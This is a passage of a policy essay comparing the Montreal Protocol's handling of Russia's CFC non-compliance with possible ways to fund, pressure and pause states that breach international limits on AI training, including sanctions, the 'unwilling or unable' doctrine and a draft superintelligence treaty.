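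The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three ways the other parties can respond when a state breaks the rules: assistance, cautions, and the suspension of "specific rights and privileges", including trade and access to funds. A committee of ten governments examines each case and recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties. A state can also report itself if it cannot comply despite its best efforts. No state reported itself to Kyoto's committee in eleven years, but five reported themselves to the ozone committee in 1995, when money was available for states that did so.

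### Russia's request for five more years

Industrialised countries had to stop using nearly all of the main ozone-damaging chemicals by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine said they might miss the deadline and asked for up to five more years. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, recounts that the five countries meant to put this request to all the parties, but the committee treated it as a self-report and split it into separate cases. The committee postponed the cases of Poland and Bulgaria, which still had a chance of complying in 1996, and told the other three countries to write plans.

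Russia mattered most because it was the region's only major producer and supplied its neighbours. It had kept to its limits until then, but it attributed this to the collapse of its economy rather than to any policy (Werksman, 1996, *Compliance and Transition*).

In December 1995 the parties responded with both help and pressure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* recommended international aid and required yearly progress reports. It also used conditionality, which means making help depend on agreed steps or results. If questions arose about Russia's reports or actions, payments would wait until Russia had settled them with the committee. The decision also limited Russia's exports of the chemicals, but the wording was so vague that lawyers could argue about what it banned. The parties adopted it despite Russia's protest that they had jumped to the harshest response on their list without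 trying the milder ones first.

The Multilateral Fund serves only developing countries, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. The GEF released it in instalments and approved the second on condition that Russia gave the committee satisfactory answers.

By 1998 Russia had also promised to stop making CFCs and halons, the main ozone-damaging chemicals, by 1 June 2000. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, the parties noted this promise and agreed to treat Russia like a party in good standing as long as it kept to its plan. They also formally cautioned that they would consider trade measures if it did not.

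Ten governments and the GEF then offered Russia's seven producers a total of $24.7 million to close. The companies would receive 30 per cent once all seven had signed and 70 per cent once independent inspectors had verified that all seven plants were permanently shut. The Russian government would have to repay the money if production resumed.

Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* confirms that it ended CFC production on 20 December 2000. The companies then received the remaining $17.3 million, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, and the World Bank planned to check the sites for another five years. Russia's figures for 2001 showed that it had stopped making and using the chemicals (the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*). Russia finished about five years late, the extra time it had asked for,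 although the parties never formally granted an extension.

### Poverty or bargaining?

There is good evidence that Russia was partly unable to comply. Its economy had collapsed, and many of the companies that used the chemicals could not afford new equipment. The head of an expert group expected a delay of up to four years without financial help. The experts also observed that doing nothing might end the use of the chemicals sooner by bankrupting the companies that depended on them, but that thousands of people across the region could lose their jobs. So Russia could have complied by 1996, but other governments thought the resulting bankruptcies and job losses unreasonable.

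Russia's legal arguments were weaker. It called the Soviet collapse force majeure and pointed out that the Soviet Union had ratified the original protocol. But Russia itself ratified the stricter 1990 version in January 1992, a few weeks after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The parties adopted the 1996 deadline by consensus later that year. Werksman concludes that Russia raised such arguments to win sympathy, not to escape the treaty.

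In other ways, Russia behaved like a negotiator. It ignored repeated requests for data on its past production and use, then supplied the full figures when the committee would not approve its plan without them. While lobbying to join the OECD, a club of rich countries, it sought the kind of aid that developing countries received. It owed the Multilateral Fund more than $54 million and wanted a temporary release from paying, arguing that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help. It also objected strongly to the trade limits, which threatened a potentially profitable business.

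In the closure plan, the government promised to use "its legal rights to force closure" if a company disobeyed, so it had the power to act. The $24.7 million in compensation was less than half of what the government owed the Multilateral Fund. Even a large state in crisis could probably have found the money for compensation over five years.

By Tallberg's test, Russia's problem would therefore be preference rather than capacity. That seems too harsh, because closing the plants without helping their customers would have left shops and food warehouses without refrigerants. Converting the customers cost another $63.7 million, and the companies paid $24.2 million of that. Most likely, Russia could not comply in time at a cost its government would accept, and it bargained hard over who would pay. The parties did not have to work out how much each cause contributed to Russia's noncompliance, because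 they had attached both money and limits to the same plan.

### When failure brings in money

Help creates moral hazard if a state stops receiving it when it succeeds. Suppose the small state in the hosted run needs an inspectorate that costs $3 million to set up in the first year and $1 million a year to run for the next four. Donors offer the state $3 million for every year it fails a test of its enforcement.

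If the state never builds the inspectorate, $2 million of each year's aid goes to foreign consultants. The other $1 million pays for salaries and vehicles that the government would otherwise have funded itself, so the government is $5 million better off after five years. If the state builds the inspectorate, the first year's aid covers the cost of setting it up. The state then passes the test, the aid stops, and the government has to spend $4 million of its own money to keep the inspectorate running. The government is therefore $9 million better off if it never builds the inspectorate.

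| **What donors pay for** | **Government's gain if it stays deficient** | **Government's gain if it builds the inspectorate** |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure:** $3 million for every year failed | $5 million | −$4 million |
| **Results:** $2 million for every year passed | $0 | $1 million |
| **Start-up and results:** $3 million at once, then $1.5 million for every year passed | $1 million | $2 million |

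Paying only for results makes the inspectorate the better choice, but the government has to find $3 million before it receives anything. A start-up grant solves that problem, although a dishonest government could take the grant and build nothing. Donors would spend $9 million on a state that used the grant properly, compared with $15 million on one they paid for failing. These invented figures leave out penalties and any wish to comply, so an honest government might build the inspectorate under any of the schemes, though its finance ministry would have a good argument against building it if donors paid for failure.

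The Russian closures at first look like an example of moral hazard, because production doubled in the two years before the companies received most of their money for stopping. The World Bank's *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004) gives the country's output as 14,196 tonnes in 1998 and 28,975 tonnes in 2000, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone.

But the companies could not have earned more compensation by making more in 2000, because the donors had set the total in 1998 and the government had agreed by May 1999 on how to divide it. More likely, the companies were selling what they could before the ban while their customers built up stocks. One maker of car parts, for example, needed a supply to last until its new equipment was ready. Even so, the agreement paid for closure without limiting what the plants produced beforehand.

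Paying for each unit of harm prevented is riskier. In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported on Russian projects that earned carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol for destroying HFC-23 and SF6, two potent greenhouse gases. The credits could be worth much more than it cost to destroy the gas. Every project raised its output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits. If an AI fund paid a state for each forbidden training run it stopped, the state might let customers start such runs so that it could be paid to stop them.

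### Conditions and the states they exclude

Payment on verified results suited the Russian factories because inspectors can easily tell whether a chemical plant has closed. An inspectorate can have an office and a budget without inspecting anything, so donors would need to keep testing it with unannounced exercises. The return of CFC-11 after the ban is a good argument for the Russian agreement's five years of checks and its duty to repay.

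Donors can also base payments on a baseline, a figure from before they offered help. Each Russian company that used the chemicals could receive a grant only up to a limit based on its past use. The usual limit for makers of spray cans was $4.40 a kilogram, so a company that had used 1,000 tonnes a year could get at most $4.4 million, however much it used after applying. Baselines give applicants a reason to exaggerate their past figures, so someone has to check them. In 2025 Armenia asked to revise its baseline for HFCs, a newer group of chemicals under the protocol. The Ozone Secretariat records that the committee found the evidence insufficient, though this does not mean that Armenia was acting in bad faith. For AI, the baseline could be the number of chips and inspectors in the country when it joined the agreement.

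End dates are hard to keep. The Russian project was due to finish in December 2001 but, after several extensions, continued until June 2004. When it ended, about $7.7 million was unspent, and sixteen approved projects had never received their grants. The World Bank mainly blames slow decisions in the environment ministry, so the companies lost the grants largely because of delays they could not control.

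The World Bank also found a strong link between co-payment and success. Arnest, which made spray cans, paid two-thirds of the cost of its project and went on to export to western Europe. Til, another spray-can maker, paid 9 per cent and failed its safety audit. But the compressor maker Holodmash paid only 13 per cent and did well. The companies that paid more may already have been richer and better run, so paying more does not prove that they were more committed.

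Co-payment also excluded some of the companies that needed help most. One refrigerator manufacturer lost its place in the project partly because it could not pay its share. The three largest refrigeration repair companies paid 5 per cent or less, but their projects still worked, apparently because their staff took part in the training. A poor state could similarly contribute staff and office space to an AI inspectorate instead of cash.

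The Russian government paid nothing. The World Bank concluded that its generous support had "allowed the Government to withdraw its own resources", and that it should perhaps have required a matching contribution. The grant paid for a specialised project office, which did much of the work. The office handled purchases, wrote Russia's reports under the protocol and in effect became the national ozone office, while the government repeatedly reorganised its environmental agencies. When the project ended, the ministry had not given anyone permanent responsibility for ozone. Foreign AI inspectors could likewise leave a country with no one permanently responsible for inspections, unless donors paired each inspector with a local official and reduced their own share of the cost every year.

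The protocol's experience with missing data suggests when conditions on funding work. In 1993 the committee invited nine countries to explain why they had not reported their baseline figures. Six came, and five countries produced the data at the meeting or shortly before it. Victor found that grants for collecting data influenced developing countries much more than the committee's questions did. Mauritania was an exception, responding almost immediately when the parties threatened to cut off its funding. The threat probably worked because Mauritania could quickly do what the parties wanted, whereas a state cannot set up an inspectorate that quickly.

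Victor calls conditionality a blunt instrument when a state making an honest effort runs into unexpected problems. It has no effect on a state that takes no money, and if donors use it too freely, some states might leave the agreement. It can also keep out the weakest states, since a ministry with two officials is the most likely to miss a reporting deadline or fill in an application badly. The FATF partly allows for this by giving the poorest countries more time. An AI fund could also pay for help with the application. To receive its first payment, a state might only have to name a responsible official, hand over its existing records and let advisers into the data centre. Later payments could depend on results.

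### Help with policing AI

No fund yet pays states to enforce limits on AI training. If one did, it could offer several kinds of help.

| **Help** | **Problem it would solve** | **Main weakness** |
|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | Officials have no power to demand records | Nobody may use the new law |
| Registry software | Chip records are missing or scattered | Owners may leave chips out |
| Shared inspectors | The state has no engineers | The inspectors may leave when the money ends |
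| A regional regulator | One data centre does not justify a national team | Each member still has to give it legal powers |
| Checks by chip makers and cloud companies | The state has no staff at all | The companies profit from the customers they check |

Help with legal drafting would be the cheapest place to start, and the OPCW already helps states draft chemical weapons laws. A new law could let officials demand invoices, but someone would still have to read them. Registry software would help that person find the data centre but would not replace the person.

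Small states could afford the engineers by sharing a regional regulator. A team of six would cost about $2.8 million a year. Split among five states, that is $560,000 each, less than 1 per cent of the price of the chips in the hosted run. The data centre's owner could cover this with an annual licence fee. The fee should go straight to the regulator, because a government that kept the money would have another reason to protect a profitable customer.

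Licence fees would raise nothing before a data centre opened, so richer countries would probably have to pay for the laws and the first inspectors. They would have a reason to, since a dangerous model trained in the small state could harm them too. But they might not keep their promises, as Russia's debt to the Multilateral Fund shows. A levy on sales of AI chips would be a steadier source of money, and would raise the most when the need for inspectors was growing fastest.

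Chip makers and cloud companies could start work sooner than a new regulator could. Cloud companies could refuse large rentals to customers they had not identified, and chip makers could check that their chips were still where buyers had declared them to be. The compliance body could test a cloud company by posing as a customer with false papers.

AI donors would have to be more careful about what they shared than the ozone projects, which deliberately gave companies modern equipment. Model laws, registry software and lessons in reading invoices would not teach anyone to build a powerful model. But a cluster of advanced chips given to inspectors for practice could be used to train AI models instead, and engineers who learned to recognise a large training run from its logs would also learn something about how to carry one out. Donors should also withhold the secret keys that chips use to sign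 their location reports.

An international team could keep the most sensitive analysis to itself and send the small state only its conclusions. The state would then depend on experts whose work it could not check, so it should be able to ask for a second opinion from a laboratory in another country.

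## Does pressure work on a powerful violator, and must it wait for proof of intent?

Technical help would not change the major power's mind in the secret run, so other governments would have to pressure it. If the violator were the United States or China, other governments would have few ways to do so, and most would also hurt the countries that used them.

### Ways to put pressure on the United States or China

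| **Pressure** | **Who could apply it to the United States** | **Who could apply it to China** | **Cost to those applying it** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | China, or the compliance body's staff | The United States, or the compliance body's staff | Spies may reveal how they found the site |
| Loss of voting or trading rights | The other parties, if the violator has no veto | The other parties, if the violator has no veto | The violator may leave the agreement |
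| Chip and equipment restrictions | Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies supply chips, memory and chip-making machines | The United States and the same suppliers | Lost sales, and retaliation |
| Financial sanctions | Nobody on a comparable scale, because so much world trade uses the dollar | The United States, preferably with Europe | Lost trade and higher prices |
| Matching suspension of duties | China | The United States | A second dangerous project |
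| Withdrawal | Any party | Any party | The end of inspections and limits |

Publicity is the easiest of these measures to use, and it helped make the Soviet Union give up its Krasnoyarsk radar. But that took years, and the radar was a building that the Soviet Union could tear down.

Taking away a violator's rights requires a vote that it cannot block. The OPCW could suspend Syria's rights because no member had a veto, but the United States and China would each have a veto on the council in the later draft agreement. Even a successful vote might lead the violator to leave, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before any penalty could take effect.

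Restrictions on chips are the form of pressure most closely related to the violation. They would hardly affect a run in progress, since the violator already has the chips, but they could make the next one harder. They are mostly theoretical against the United States, because the main suppliers rely on American technology, customers or military protection. China already faces such restrictions, and a government can't threaten to impose one that is already in force, though it could offer to lift it. China can also retaliate, because it refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

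If one major power breaks the training limit, its rival could start its own run in response. This threat may deter a violation, but carrying it out would add to the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. The rival could instead suspend other duties, such as sharing technical data or approving chip sales, while keeping its own laboratories below the limit.

Withdrawal can also fail to restore compliance. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, but Russia did not return to compliance. In 2025, Russia announced that it would no longer abide by the treaty.

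### How often sanctions change policy

The best figures on pressure come from research on economic sanctions. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research and describes a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Studies of large datasets found that about a quarter of imposed sanctions changed the target's policy. Thirty years ago, most political scientists thought that sanctions did not work, but they had mainly studied famous cases such as the American sanctions on Cuba, which were famous partly because they had gone on so long without success.

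That figure has a selection problem too. Governments usually threaten sanctions before they impose them, and a state that would give in has good reason to do so at that stage. Imposed sanctions therefore fall mostly on states that have already decided to resist. When researchers count threats as well, targets change their policies in more than half of cases. That count still leaves out states that never misbehave because they expect sanctions. It may also overstate how well threats work, because governments choose when to make them and may prefer disputes they expect to win.

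Neither figure is a good guide to how a major power would respond. Countries that impose sanctions are usually larger than their targets, whereas the United States and China have the two largest economies in the world. Sanctions are also less effective when both sides expect further conflicts, probably because giving way once could invite more demands. Whether a target gives in depends on how its losses from sanctions compare with the value of the disputed policy, and a government that expects a decisive military advantage from a model would accept heavy losses to get it.

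Russia is the closest recent example of pressure on a powerful violator. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom imposed wide-ranging sanctions. Scholars almost universally expected the sanctions to damage Russia's economy without making it leave Ukraine, and it was still fighting when Felbermayr and colleagues wrote in late 2024. Russia found other customers, with China and India taking close to 75 per cent of its crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26 per cent in 2021. One analysis they cite concludes that closer trade with China, India and Turkey may have more than made up for what Russia lost. China would be even harder to isolate, because far more countries depend on trade with it.

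Third countries can therefore decide whether sanctions hurt the target. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models a country that imposes sanctions, a target, and a bystander that trades with both. Acting alone, the first country can reduce the target's welfare by about 1.45 per cent at most, even with a complete embargo. To do more it needs the bystander's help, but the target can also bid for the bystander's support. Some medium-strength sanctions then become impossible, because the first country can achieve mild sanctions alone at little loss to itself, which makes its offers to pay for the bystander's help less credible. The percentage depends on the model's assumptions and is not an estimate for the United States or China, but the competition for third countries' support is realistic.

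The United Nations could not impose sanctions on either major power, because both can veto them in the Security Council. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, counted 596 active sanctions at the end of 2023, of which the UN was responsible for 6 per cent and the United States for 47 per cent. They also found that Western sanctions had pushed China, Russia, Iran and North Korea into closer cooperation. Under an AI agreement, sanctions could similarly push a violator towards new partners who would sell it chips or host its data centres.

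Sanctions are slow as well. Those that governments imposed in the 2010s lasted 2.7 years on average, not counting those still in force, while the secret training run could be over within months. Threats made in advance are more promising, especially if the demand is precise and the expected cost is high. Parties could write the penalty into the agreement so that, for example, chip sales to a state stop automatically if it refuses inspectors for a week. A major power might still ignore the threat, but it would know the penalty before it began training.

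### Acting before the cause is known

A model trained above the limit is equally dangerous whether the host government ordered the training, ignored it or did not know about it. Once training ends, the developer can copy the model to other countries, and determining the government's motives later will not bring the copies back. This is a strong argument for stopping a run before anyone has established its cause.

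*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes the argument furthest. Article XII of the draft would let any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement. The party would need credible evidence that the target was developing superintelligent AI in breach of the rules, or was about to. It could sabotage the work with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force.

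The draft places several limits on such actions:

- They must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort.
- Except in an emergency, milder steps come first, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It may not use the action to annex territory or change the government.

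Other parties would agree not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions. The council would review each action only afterwards. Since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

Article XII makes no exception for a host government that was unwilling or unable to stop the run. Under the draft, any unauthorised run above the limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, so even the hosted run could qualify. The word "necessary" gives the small state some protection, because bombing a data centre is not necessary if its government will close the customer's account when asked. But the milder steps named in the article are all forms of pressure, and they do not include an offer of technical help, which would be the obvious first step in the hosted run.

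The precedents in the draft's notes also concern weaker states. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so Article XII would probably be enforceable only against countries that could not retaliate. The draft accepts that military action is dangerous, but argues that the threat of it is needed to deter governments that underestimate the risks of superintelligence.

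### Force against "unwilling or unable" states

Some governments already claim a right to use force against an armed group in another country, without that country's consent, if its government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group from attacking. Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, count at least ten countries that openly rely on this doctrine, including the United States, Israel and Turkey. They observe that both supporters and opponents usually treat "unwilling" and "unable" as interchangeable, so a country faces the same use of force whether its government is weak or complicit.

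The doctrine is not settled law. The legal website Lawfare lists Brazil, Mexico, Cuba, Ecuador, Venezuela and Syria as objectors. Many critics argue that the UN Charter permits self-defence only against attacks by a state or by groups that a state sends to fight for it. They also see the doctrine as an invention of a few powerful countries. Russia used the doctrine to justify attacking Chechen rebels in Georgia but backed away from it when other countries bombed Syria.

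Israel's air strikes on Hamas officials in Qatar on 9 September 2025 show how broadly "unwilling" can be interpreted. Qatar has a functioning government that controls its territory, so it was hardly unable to act. It was hosting the officials while it mediated between Hamas and Israel. *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike* (Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh, 2026) warns that if mediation counts as unwillingness, states may stop offering to mediate. A rival that wanted faster results could similarly accuse a government of being unwilling while it was negotiating with an AI company to hand over its model.

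States that use the doctrine also tend to judge themselves leniently. In Dawn's *Kabul* (2026), an opinion article in a Pakistani newspaper, a former law minister argues that Pakistan may strike Afghanistan because the Afghan authorities are both unable and unwilling to stop terrorists, but that India may not strike Pakistan because Pakistan is able and willing. An article in South Asian Voices (2026) warned that Pakistan's strikes would make it harder for the country to object to a future Indian attack. Similar disputes would be likely if each party to an AI agreement could decide for itself that another had failed.

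Blum and Goldberg would keep a limited right to act, based on necessity rather than self-defence, but would make compensation depend on why the territorial government didn't help. In English and American private law, a person may enter a neighbour's land to escape a serious danger but generally has to pay for any damage. By the same reasoning, a state that acts on the territory of a government that was unable to help should compensate that government for any damage except to legitimate targets. It would not owe compensation to a government that was unwilling to help.

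This idea would suit the hosted run even if nobody used force. Suppose the compliance body has the data centre's power shut off for two days, and forty lawful customers lose their work. The other parties could pay for those losses if the small state had been unable to act, but not if it had been protecting the violator. Investigating which was true could take months without delaying the shutdown. Compensation would give a guilty government another reason to feign incapacity, so the parties should pay only after the investigation.

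### What a wrong accusation costs

A wrong accusation also does harm, so the danger of a forbidden run doesn't justify every kind of haste. If other states punish a major power for a run that never took place, that power may suspend its obligations or leave the agreement. The world would then lose inspections and limits that still worked. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that governments can confidently accuse a state of having weapons that no longer exist.

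Small states are more likely to respond by hiding their problems. Suppose a ministry discovers the hosted run and knows that the compliance body punishes every host, whatever the cause. Reporting the run would cost the state $100 million in lost chip imports. If the ministry says nothing, other countries have a 30 per cent chance of finding out, so the expected cost is $30 million. The ministry therefore has a financial reason to keep quiet, and the compliance body loses its best source of information. An exemption for states that promptly report and stop a run would remove that reason.

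Sanctions can also outlast the problem they were meant to solve. Sabatini and Isard criticise sanctions that stay in place because nobody planned how to end them, and recommend setting a limited, public goal from the start. Such a goal matters most for a wrongly accused state, which cannot hand over a secret model it never trained. If handing over the model is the condition for lifting the sanctions, they may never end.

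### Setting a threshold for pressure

The threshold for punishment, *p* > *W* / (*W* + *E*), compares the probability that a violation was deliberate with the harms of wrongly punishing a state (*W*) and wrongly excusing one (*E*). It assumes that punishment works, but the record of sanctions shows that it often fails. Let *s* be the chance that pressure changes a guilty state's behaviour. Pressure then prevents an expected harm of only *s* × *E*, so it is worthwhile if

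*p* × *s* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which is the same as

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *s* × *E*)

The less likely pressure is to work, the more certain a compliance body should be before applying it. The figures below are invented. In them, the secret run is very probably deliberate because it took place at a state-controlled site, and a small state is easier to influence than a major power.

| | **Secret run** | **Hosted run, when discovered** | **Hosted run, after three months of inaction** |
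|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability that it was deliberate (*p*)** | 90% | 20% | 80% |
| **Harm of wrongly punishing (*W*)** | $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Harm of wrongly excusing (*E*)** | $40 billion | $300 million | $300 million |
| **Chance that pressure works (*s*)** | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| **Threshold** | 67% | 40% | 40% |
| **Apply pressure?** | Yes | No | Yes |

The small state should receive help at first. Pressure becomes worthwhile if the state leaves the account open for three months after the compliance body names the customer.

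The result for the secret run is less certain. The 25 per cent chance of success is the average for imposed sanctions, most of which larger countries imposed on smaller ones. If the chance against a major power were only 5 per cent, the threshold would rise to 91 per cent, and sanctions would no longer be worthwhile even though the state was almost certainly guilty. But the calculation leaves out the effect on other states. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that sanctions can be useful even when they fail, because they make later threats believable. That would justify pressure at a lower probability of guilt.

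### Containing first and diagnosing afterwards

A temporary stop needs a different calculation, because the state's motives do not affect the danger. What matters is *q*, the probability that the run breaks the limit. If *C* is the cost of stopping a lawful run and *H* is the harm of letting a forbidden one finish, a stop is worthwhile when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

In the hosted run, *C* is small. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, pausing 2,000 of them for two weeks costs about $1.3 million. If a forbidden run would do $300 million of harm, even a 1 per cent chance that the customer is breaking the limit would justify the pause.

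A compliance body that acted on such weak suspicions would mostly stop lawful work, and cloud companies would soon resist its orders. It should first check the invoice against the limit and ask the customer what the work is for. A short pause in the work makes sense if the customer gives no answer or an implausible one, with compensation for customers who turn out to be innocent.

The same formula allows an early stop in the secret run. If a needless pause would cost the major power $2 billion in delays and exposed secrets, and a forbidden run would do $40 billion of harm, the threshold is about 5 per cent. But the order would be hard to enforce. The small state's government can tell a utility to cut the power, but nobody can do this to a major power without its cooperation, so the compliance body can only ask it to stop unless another country is prepared to attack.

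The draft mentions some alternatives, intended mainly for states that withdraw. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. They could also require regular approval from several countries to keep new chips running, or place important data centres in third countries that could seize them. A switch that only paused the chips would be better for containment, because a mistake could be reversed. But each government would worry that its rival might use the switch during a crisis, and a hidden cluster would probably not have one.

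Even a polite request to stop is hard to make neutral. The target will want to know why the compliance body chose its data centre, and its rivals will treat the request as evidence of guilt. The target also loses time during a pause while its competitors continue to work.

Rules that apply automatically to everyone would look less like an accusation. Under such a rule in the draft from If Anyone Builds It, the owner of a group of AI chips must switch them off if the agency's methods cannot give enough assurance about how they are being used, and inspectors check that they stay off. Broken equipment could cause this gap in the evidence as easily as cheating could. A state that had accepted the rule in advance, and had seen other countries obey it, would find it harder to call a shutdown hostile.

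The accuser could also accept the same pause it requests. If the United States asked China to pause a suspicious cluster for ten days, it could pause one of similar size under inspection for the same period. An innocent China would not fall behind its main rival, and a refusal would be more informative than a refusal of a one-sided demand. The request would still not be fully neutral, because the United States could choose a time when its own cluster had little to do. An independent technical team could reduce that problem by choosing both clusters and the starting date.
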